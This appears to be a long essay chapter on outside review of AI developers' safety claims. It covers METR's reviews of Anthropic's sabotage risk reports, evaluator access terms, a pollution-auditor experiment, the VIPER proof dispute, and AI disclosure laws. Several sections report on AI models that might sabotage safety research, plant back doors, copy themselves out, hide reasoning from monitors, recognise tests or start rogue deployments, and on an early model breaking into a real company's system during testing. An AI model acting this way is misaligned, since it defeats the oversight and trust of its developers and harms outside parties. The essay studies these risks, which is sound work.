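METR then gives each main claim three marks, for whether the developer clearly presented enough evidence, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR itself believes the claim based on evidence from any source. These marks can differ. For example, if the maker of the warehouse truck argues that it is safe because nobody in the office has seen it hit anyone, a reviewer can reject the argument but still conclude from the braking records that the truck is safe.

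Reviewers need to check assumptions separately, because reading the text does not reveal the ones a developer left out. For its first review, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of facts it expected the argument to rest on and asked Anthropic to confirm them.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic has said that an outside evaluator needs four things: expertise, financial and operational independence, access to information about how the developer trained and safeguarded its models, and freedom to publish. The expertise includes being able to notice when a test has failed because the model was only pretending to behave well. Few reviews so far have met all four requirements.

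### The pilot of October 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses the risk that Anthropic's models would act against their developers' intentions and so contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It rates this "sabotage risk" as "very low, but not fully negligible". The report avoids the term "safety case" because it describes a level of risk and does not argue that the risk is below a limit set in advance. METR, the outside reviewer, therefore had to judge a verbal rating with no number attached.

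The argument covered nine ways in which sabotage might happen. A model might quietly do poor work on safety research, for instance, or plant a back door in code, or copy itself out of the company's computers. Three general claims about Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, made all nine less likely:

- it was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes;
- it could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks;
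- it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

Bowman and colleagues did not think these claims were enough on their own, so they also considered each of the nine routes separately.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team of critics, and sample data from earlier tests. METR also interviewed staff and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

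METR agreed with the rating. It fully accepted that Opus 4 was unreliable, but only "mostly" agreed about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. Its main worry was that a model might act on a bad motive without writing it down, so people monitoring its written reasoning would miss it. METR thought this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models, and believed Opus 4 was in any case not capable enough to pose a significant risk of sabotage.

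In the public version of Anthropic (2025), the company redacted passages that could help people misuse its models, or that were commercially sensitive without enough benefit to the public. METR compared this version with the unredacted one, confirmed that it marks every cut, and found the cuts reasonable. The only cuts that affected METR's conclusions were details of how much Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, differed from earlier models. At METR's request, Anthropic added a summary of these details. It discloses that METR received an estimate of how much more computation went into Opus 4 than into earlier models, but doesn't give the estimate.

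The review also changed the report. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version lists nine minor and three significant ones. Bowman and colleagues revised their list of threats, and Anthropic changed its training to make its models' written reasoning easier to monitor. It is hard to find comparable changes in the Nimrod safety case.

METR was careless in one place, calling the risk "low" in its summary but "very low" in its detailed assessment. Ten months later, Anthropic changed a rating from one of these to the other.

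### Agreeing with the conclusion and not the reasons

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, as "very low but not negligible". It argued that its training was unlikely to produce a model with coherent dangerous goals, that its tests had found no such goals, and that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide them from the tests. It added that the model was too limited at secret reasoning and long plans to do great harm under monitoring.

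The claim about hiding matters a great deal, because if a model can fool the tests, they will find nothing even when there is a problem. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) marks that claim "uncertain". METR expected the model to recognise many of Anthropic's artificial test scenarios. It also knew that the tests had missed minor misbehaviour, which suggested that they might have missed something worse. Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do on its own was a small survey of Anthropic employees.

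METR nevertheless agreed with the overall rating. It accepted that the model would struggle to do great harm under monitoring, although it thought the reasoning for this had significant gaps too. It also relied on evidence from outside the report. Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, and METR (2026) says it would have been less confident otherwise.

That evidence was weaker than it seemed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real company's system during a cybersecurity test in January 2026. The model had been told that it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic discovered this only in August. METR's statement was still true, since the break-in happened in testing and not in public use, but the value of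 a clean record depends on how thoroughly people have looked for incidents. A model that quietly spoiled safety research inside a company would not cause a public incident.

Anthropic redacted five passages from the public version. METR accepted all five, though it thought some of the information in one passage could have been published with little harm, and it said that none of the redacted material had much influence on its conclusions. Among other things, Anthropic told METR privately that an experiment on how well Opus 4.6 could carry out secret side tasks had problems with its method and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about the skill but slightly more worried about Anthropic's other experiments.

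In May, METR reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. This argument also relied on a staff survey. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents, offered answer choices that were too coarse, and was poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, the argument left out the possibility that AI might speed up AI research dramatically before it could fully automate it.

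METR agreed with the conclusion because its own tests of Opus 4.6 supported it and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

It would therefore be accurate to say that METR agreed with Anthropic in all three reviews, but misleading about the last one. The difference matters for later models. If a model is safe mainly because it is not capable enough to be dangerous, that conclusion no longer holds when the developer builds a more capable one. A sound argument about safeguards might carry over to the next model, but METR's reviews give little reason to think that Anthropic had such an argument.

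### Four companies at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examines whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning.

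METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand strong security and monitoring. It expected this to change substantially within months.

None of the companies could block publication, but each could drop out silently at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. A company with something embarrassing to hide would have had the strongest reason to leave, so the four that stayed may look better than the industry as a whole.

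METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment. Each of these choices can be defended, but they all favour the companies, and a reader cannot tell how much difference they made.

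### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August describes the risks as they stood on 15 July. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model, called only "Model 2", which Anthropic uses internally. As ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". (Misalignment here means roughly that a model is working towards something its developers would object to.)

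The argument is more formal than the earlier ones. Anthropic divides the risk into three parts: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations. It then breaks each part down into

probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

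The arithmetic is correct, but Anthropic mostly gives the terms in words rather than numbers. For example, it calls unknown, severe and broad misalignment "very unlikely" and its harm "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader who takes these to mean 5 per cent and 60 per cent will conclude that 2 per cent of the possible harm remains, while one who takes them to mean 1 per cent and 80 per cent will get 0.2 per cent.

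Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", such as reasoning or acting without Anthropic noticing. If the models do have them, Anthropic having seen no signs of severe misalignment is only weak evidence that they aren't severely misaligned. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would then fail too.

The newsletter writer thezvi explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that these claims alone would have supported a rating of "very low", and that Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. That is a sensible way to treat doubt about an argument, and close to what Ord and colleagues recommend. Thezvi agrees with the rating but not with all the reasons, and doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour, given how long it took to notice that its cybersecurity tests had internet access. Anthropic's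 Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

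Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review but did neither. It had left some examples out of the public version of its own report. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public would not have known this without a reviewer who had read both versions.

METR had much more access for its next review. It spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself was much of the reason. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought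 it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The redactions were heavy this time. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's admission that the redacted material included some of the findings that had most influenced its view of the risk. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. He may well be right, but the public then has to take the most important part of the review on trust.

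A few days later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. The company kept the misalignment rating at "low" and decided that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research. Thezvi argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that nobody could be confident of that after reading METR's estimate. METR could only publish its opinion, because the decision was Anthropic's to make.

### Who can cut, block or delay a review

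In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. Infobae reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

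So far METR is the only evaluator with these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes Anthropic's two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish them.

Anthropic compared the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison weakens Anthropic's case, because large banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and procedures developed over decades. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

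OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and in November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess four claims agreed in advance, such as that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. Agreeing on the claims beforehand makes clear what Apollo is judging, but also keeps it from examining problems that nobody thought to include.

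Under the terms in OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. It may also request delays to publication.

The rule about conversations is stricter. Suppose an engineer mentions to Apollo that somebody switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

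Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. The terms fall short of what Altman promised, but they are much better than in June, when OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve an evaluation of its GPT-5.6 Sol model by METR (2026).

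| Review | Could the developer block it? | What could the developer remove? |
|---|---|---|
| METR on four companies, May 2026 | No, but each could withdraw silently | Its own non-public information |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Yes | Anything, since it had to approve the text |
| METR on Anthropic's misalignment rating, October 2026 | Yes | Anything, though it removed nothing |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | No | Information in categories fixed in advance |
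| Apollo inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | No, but it can request a delay | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable |

Developers' power to block reviews affects how much readers can learn from the published ones. Suppose half of all reviews find a serious problem and developers block half of those. Only a third of the published reviews will then report a serious problem, even though every one is honest.

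### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how incentives affect auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting plants to have private auditors measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 plants and randomly selected about half of them for new rules, which lasted two years:

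- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technicians went back to some of the plants, chosen at random, and repeated the measurements. These were called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Where plants still chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7 per cent of the plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot). The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

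Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest people with honest ones. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. It does show that auditors measuring the same chimneys can produce mostly honest or mostly useless reports, depending on who hires them and checks their work.

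### What carries over to AI

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, but it depends on AI companies for access and free use of their models. A company can decide not to invite it back, and METR's own account of the four-company report shows that this matters. The equivalent of a central fund would be a body that arranges access for the reviewer, so that a company couldn't respond to a harsh review by refusing the reviewer access next time.

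Random assignment needs a pool of qualified reviewers. Gujarat had plenty of people who could sample emissions from a chimney, but only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model, and they specialise. SecureBio and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, could not easily do each other's work. A lottery among three or four qualified groups would still stop a company from picking the most lenient one.

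Back-checks can cover only part of a review of AI safety claims. A second team could recount a survey, rerun a test or search the same logs again, much as a second technician can put a probe in the same chimney. But nobody can measure the true chance of an AI catastrophe to see whether "low" was right. If a reviewer has got ten checks wrong and the second team repeats a random fifth of all the reviewer's checks, there is about an 89 per cent chance that it will repeat at least one of the ten. That would have been a good way to find the miscounted survey answer, but it would not settle whether the survey was good evidence.

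The risk also differs. Many auditors in Gujarat reported false numbers, and there is no sign that METR has ever done so. AI reviewers are more likely to omit or soften findings, which the experiment did not measure. The factories also had a reason to respond to honest reports, because the regulator could punish them. So the experiment is a strong argument against letting a developer choose its own reviewer, but the 80 per cent figure can't be used to estimate how much AI reviews would improve.

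### Proposals for auditing frontier AI

Most proposals for AI auditing concentrate on one part of the problem. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) focuses on access. An auditor who can only send a model questions may miss flaws visible in its internal workings, or in the developer's code, data and documents. Fuller access would help with expertise and evidence, but it is not enough to make an audit reliable, since the auditors in Gujarat also had access to the plants they inspected.

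*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) draws on audits in finance, health and environmental regulation, and focuses on institutions. Its recommendations include a national system for reporting incidents and an independent board to accredit and oversee auditors. Such a board could also run a lottery and order back-checks, so this proposal comes closest to the Gujarat reforms.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines four levels of assurance so that readers can tell a light review from a deep one. The levels range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checking that would hold even if the developer were trying to deceive the auditor. Such a label would be useful on METR's reviews, since the one from October 2026 drew on a single document and the one from November drew on 11 weeks of internal data. But a reviewer with a high level of access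 could still depend on the developer's goodwill.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. Competition might attract more experts to the field. But each company would choose and pay its own examiner, as in the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. To avoid repeating that failure, the government would have to check results often and withdraw licences from lenient regulators.

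Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that Google has called for government-overseen audits of frontier models. Whether these audits would be stricter than the present arrangements depends on who picks the auditors and who can edit their reports.

Of these ideas, an independent body that assigns reviewers and secures their access has the best evidence behind it. Levels of assurance would be easier to adopt, because reviewers could start using them without anyone's permission.

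### Does only the developer know enough?

A developer might object that no outsider can understand its models well enough to judge them, and METR's March 2026 review partly supports this. METR dropped one criticism after Anthropic privately explained why the model's behaviour had changed. It downgraded another, about whether training rewarded the model for seeking power, after Anthropic described additional scans of its training tasks. A reviewer who had seen only the public report would have published both criticisms unchanged.

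But this is a reason to give reviewers more information rather than do without them. The flaws METR found in Anthropic's staff survey could be found by someone who was willing to read it sceptically and had no stake in the answer, even without special knowledge of how Claude works.

Developers also know less about their own models than the objection assumes. After learning that some of its cybersecurity tests had been connected to the internet, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth break-in, by the early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic noticed those transcripts only while gathering material to share with METR, before METR had examined anything.

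The number of transcripts is a harder problem. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review. Six people working 2,000 hours a year and spending one minute on each transcript would need almost 13 years to read these. Anthropic used Claude to read them, and outside reviewers will have to use AI too. If they use the model under review, whatever makes it misbehave might also make it overlook misbehaviour. They can reduce this risk by using another company's model, and by planting transcripts of known incidents to see how many the AI finds.

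The supply of independent experts may also shrink. Hashim describes AI companies hiring economists, philosophers and policy advisers who had commented on them from outside, and reports that an entry-level economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times what many professors do. A developer that hired most of the people able to judge it would itself create the shortage of qualified outsiders it objects to.

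Anthropic may be the best judge of how likely Claude is to sabotage the company's research, but it has no special knowledge of how much of that risk other people should have to accept. The same would be true of any developer, even one that understood its models perfectly.

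## Regulators and courts as judges

Regulators and courts can force a company to hand over records or pay for a false statement, but they often take years. METR could disagree with Anthropic's risk ratings, but it had neither of these powers. In 1991 the High Court in London nearly had to decide what it means to say a computer chip has been proved correct.

### What the VIPER proofs covered

Researchers at Britain's Ministry of Defence designed the VIPER microprocessor for uses in which a fault could kill people, such as nuclear plants and railway signals. Nobody can test a chip exhaustively, so they set out to prove that its detailed design matched a formal specification. MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* that New Scientist called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip".

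Two of the designers, Cullyer and Pygott, also made a strong claim. In *Application of formal methods to the VIPER microprocessor* (1987), they reported using formal methods to prove that the circuits conformed to the top-level specification, down to the individual logic gates.

Avra Cohn of Cambridge University, who carried out the machine-checked proofs under a subcontract, described a much narrower result. The designers had described VIPER at several levels of detail, and a proof could show that one level did what the level above it required. Cohn (1989), in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, set out how far the work had got:

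| Level | What Cohn had proved |
|---|---|
| Top-level specification: what each instruction should do | Nothing, since a proof cannot show that a specification matches what the designers want |
| Major-state model: the sequence of events in each instruction | That it matches the top level |
| Block model: the arithmetic unit, memory and other parts | How the model behaves, but not that this matches the top level |
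| Gates and transistors | Nothing, since her project stopped at the block model |
| The chip itself | Nothing, since people can only observe and measure a physical object |

The one finished comparison also left out the arithmetic. Both descriptions use the same symbol for the arithmetic unit, and the proof doesn't depend on what that unit computes, so it would still hold if VIPER added numbers incorrectly.

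Cohn found small errors in the top-level specification and the major-state model, but the chips did not seem to have them. The manufacturers had apparently worked from different design documents, and they were already advertising the chips when work on the block model began. So even a complete proof would have had only an informal connection to the chips on sale.

Cohn praised the designers and wanted verification to succeed, but warned that "a sharp watch must be kept for unqualified claims". Her own work shows how easily a qualification gets lost. She had published the finished comparison in *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor* (1987), and only the subtitle, "the first level", indicates how much of VIPER it covers.

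*Proof and the computer* (MacKenzie, 1996) distinguishes formal proof, in which every step follows the rules of a logic, from rigorous argument, which is what most mathematicians produce. Cohn meant formal proof. Martyn Thomas, who ran the software company Praxis, made the fair objection that if only formal proof counts, most of mathematics is unproved. If rigorous argument also counts, the designers could count their own arguments about the gates as proof. But a buyer who reads "proved" can't tell which meaning the seller intends.

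### The lawsuit

Charter Technologies, a small British company, had licensed VIPER technology from the ministry. According to MacKenzie, it sued in 1991, alleging among other things that the ministry had misrepresented the design as proved. The ministry contested the claim, but Charter went into liquidation before trial, so no judge ruled on what "proof" means.

A judge might not have needed to choose between logicians and mathematicians. In a misrepresentation case, the court asks what the statement would have conveyed to a reasonable person in the buyer's position, whether that was false, and whether the buyer relied on it. Someone who hears that a design has been proved down to the gates will probably assume that no step is missing, and the court could have compared that assumption with Cohn's account. The ministry could have replied that Charter was a technical company and should have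 asked what the proofs covered.

MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, saw a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof". The dispute was also about a dropped condition, which is easier for a court to judge than what "proof" means.

### What AI developers may say about risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier AI developers from making "any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their frontier models, or about how they manage that risk (quoted in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*). The ban applies to all frontier developers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their published safety frameworks.

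The law exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, so honest belief alone is not enough. For example, Anthropic published its February 2026 risk rating for Claude Opus 4.6 before it knew about the January break-in. One break-in doesn't make the rating false, but if somebody challenged it, Anthropic's ignorance would help to show good faith. Whether the rating was reasonable would depend partly on how hard the company had looked for such incidents, which a court could examine without estimating the risk itself.

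*California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of a kind the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. A false claim that a model never gives dangerous medical advice would normally fall outside this ban, though other consumer law might cover it.

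California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million and had no good-faith exemption, according to a California Assembly analysis. For a developer that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers in the California Legislature's summary, so a smaller developer that makes a false statement breaks the law but does not face this fine.

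Officials also need evidence that a statement is false. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that large developers must publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part, though they don't have to hire any. Developers can redact what they publish if they give a reason, such as protecting trade secrets. Employees may be the best source of evidence about what a company left out, and the California law, SB 53, protects those who report violations.

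In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability "high", and the group argued that OpenAI's own framework then required safeguards that were missing. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The state does not appear to have fined anyone under the law so far. An enforcement case based on this accusation would be about whether the condition about autonomy was part of OpenAI's published promise.

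New York's version, the RAISE Act, does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* reports that the act bans materially false or misleading statements in the disclosures it requires. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators cut these maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

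The RAISE Act originally forbade developers to "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions", according to the National Law Review. Suppose a developer reports that a model passed all 3,000 safety tests, but leaves out that the model recognised nine in ten of them as tests. Although every word of the report is true, a court could still find it misleading because of the impression it gives. A law that names omissions makes that case easier to argue.

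The European Union goes further and asks developers to give their reasons. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter must give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed justification for accepting a model's serious risks. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which in effect makes it a conditional guarantee.

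The code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test the model. A developer can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a similar one already assessed, or if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The full justification goes to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. Meta declined to sign the code, though it still has to comply with the act.

The Commission can demand documents from developers. Since August 2026 it can also fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. A fine of that size could change what a company decides to publish, but California's $1 million fine probably would not.

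### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

California has already decided a case about how Tesla described an AI-controlled product, specifically the names it gave its driver-assistance features. Since 2022 a state law has prohibited names that would lead a reasonable person to think such a feature makes a car self-driving, according to Trellis' *California DMV Seeks Suspension of Tesla's Licenses Over Self-Driving Claims*.

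California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) objected to Tesla's use of the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a sentence the company had used since May 2021. The DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) quotes the sentence, in which Tesla claimed to have designed the system to be able to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not do this, and the driver had to stay alert throughout.

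An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and found the names misleading. The judge wrote that "Autopilot" belonged to "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and sales licences in the state for 30 days. In December the DMV adopted the findings but put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently, and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin.

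Tesla had already renamed the other feature "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (February 2026) confirmed that the agency would not suspend either licence.

The company sued the DMV the same month. It called the ruling "factually wrong, legally flawed, and unconstitutional" in its complaint, according to Creative Bloq's *Tesla insists it isn't guilty of false advertising*. The DMV replied that it would defend the findings in court. heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports that the case is before the Superior Court of California, and it still appears to be pending.

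Tesla's main defence is that it always told drivers to supervise the car. Tesla also says the California DMV called no consumers as witnesses and relied on "a single law professor" (KFI AM 640, *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute*, 2026).

The disclaimers are a weak answer, because many people see a product's name without reading the small print. The sentence about "no action required" also contradicts them. The complaint about witnesses is stronger. A survey could measure what buyers understand by "Autopilot", much as Budescu and colleagues measured what people understand by "very unlikely". A regulator that relies on expert opinion leaves doubts that a fairly cheap survey could have removed.

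The new name at least includes the missing condition, though in brackets at the end, like Manheim's "modulo assumptions".

Private buyers have had more trouble. In October 2026 a federal appeals court broke up a class action by Tesla drivers because there was no evidence that they had all seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider. If the decision stands, each driver may have to sue alone, which few will do over the price of a software option. Enforcement against false statements that harm many people a little will then depend mostly on regulators.

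### The statement and the machine

In an ordinary civil case in California, the side making a claim generally has to prove it by a "preponderance of the evidence", which the Santa Barbara Superior Court explains as showing that it is more likely than not to be true. The standard applies to the facts that the law makes relevant. It seems far too low for questions about rare disasters, but those facts may not include the rate of disasters.

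Suppose the maker of the warehouse truck promises in a brochure, "with 95 per cent confidence", fewer than one strike per 10,000 hours. Its only evidence is a 10,000-hour trial without a strike. A buyer might have to wait years for enough accidents to prove that the true rate is higher. But the buyer could use the maker's own log to show that the trial was only a third as long as that confidence level requires, so the statement about confidence is false even if the truck is perfectly safe.

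A statement about a dangerous machine can also be accurate. A maker who writes "we have not tested this truck near people" has misled nobody, even if the truck is dangerous. A court that finds a statement is not misleading has therefore not found that the machine is safe. The Tesla decision likewise did not depend on how often the cars crash.

The buyer may need a court order to get the maker's log. The court can penalise a company that refuses to comply, but an order does not always produce the evidence. In a lawsuit over a fatal 2019 crash in Florida, Tesla said that it could not recover some Autopilot data from the car. According to IBTimes UK's *Tesla's Missing Autopilot Data Showed It Detected A Hazard Before Fatal Crash*, the victims' lawyers recovered the data with a hacker's help, and it showed that the car had detected the hazard seconds before impact but had not triggered emergency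 braking.

The driver admitted that his phone had distracted him, but the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, and a federal judge has upheld the $243 million verdict. Without the lawsuit, the public would probably never have learned what the car had detected.

Courts and regulators are slow, though. That verdict came about six years after the crash. In the naming case, four years and seven months passed between the first use of the "no action required" sentence and the DMV's decision. Tesla argued in its defence that the department had known about the name "Autopilot" since 2014. This is a poor excuse for misleading buyers, but it is reasonable to criticise the department for the delay. Anthropic replaced its February 2026 risk rating within six months, and a ruling on that rating in 2030 would concern a model that few people still used. It could set a standard for later statements,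 but it would come too late for anyone who had relied on the rating.

A judge needs less technical knowledge when the dispute is about a dropped condition. The judge can compare the brochure with the theorem, as an editor can, and see that the brochure leaves out the condition about the brakes. It is much harder to judge whether a developer's tests would have caught a model that was hiding its abilities, because specialists themselves disagree about that. Expert witnesses can explain the disagreement, but each side chooses its own, which causes some of the same trouble as with the auditors in Gujarat. A court could appoint its own expert, if it can find one who works for neither the developer nor its rivals.

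### Does liability make developers say less?

If false statements about risk are punishable, a cautious lawyer may advise a company to make fewer statements. "Our annual risk is below one in 1,000" is easier to challenge than "we take safety seriously", although it is much more useful to readers.

In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one side worried that the penalty would discourage companies from discussing catastrophic risk. Somebody objected that companies already had reasons to avoid the subject, and the reply was that those reasons could still get stronger. The post's author accepted that this effect could make the penalty harmful on its own, but thought it would do more good than harm if the law also forced companies to publish enough detail.

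Research on company finances suggests that the threat of lawsuits reduces what companies disclose, and that an exception for careful statements can restore some of that disclosure. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, studied American companies that shareholders had sued over their disclosures, and found that the companies provided less information afterwards. In 1995 Congress gave companies more protection from lawsuits over forecasts that came with meaningful warnings, and Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that high-technology companies then published more forecasts. These studies are about earnings, however, and investors may press companies for forecasts harder than anyone presses an AI developer for an estimate of catastrophe.

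SB 53 has such an exception, but it also requires large developers to publish their risk assessments. These can be vague because the law does not require a number. A developer can call a risk "low" without saying how low, as Anthropic has done.

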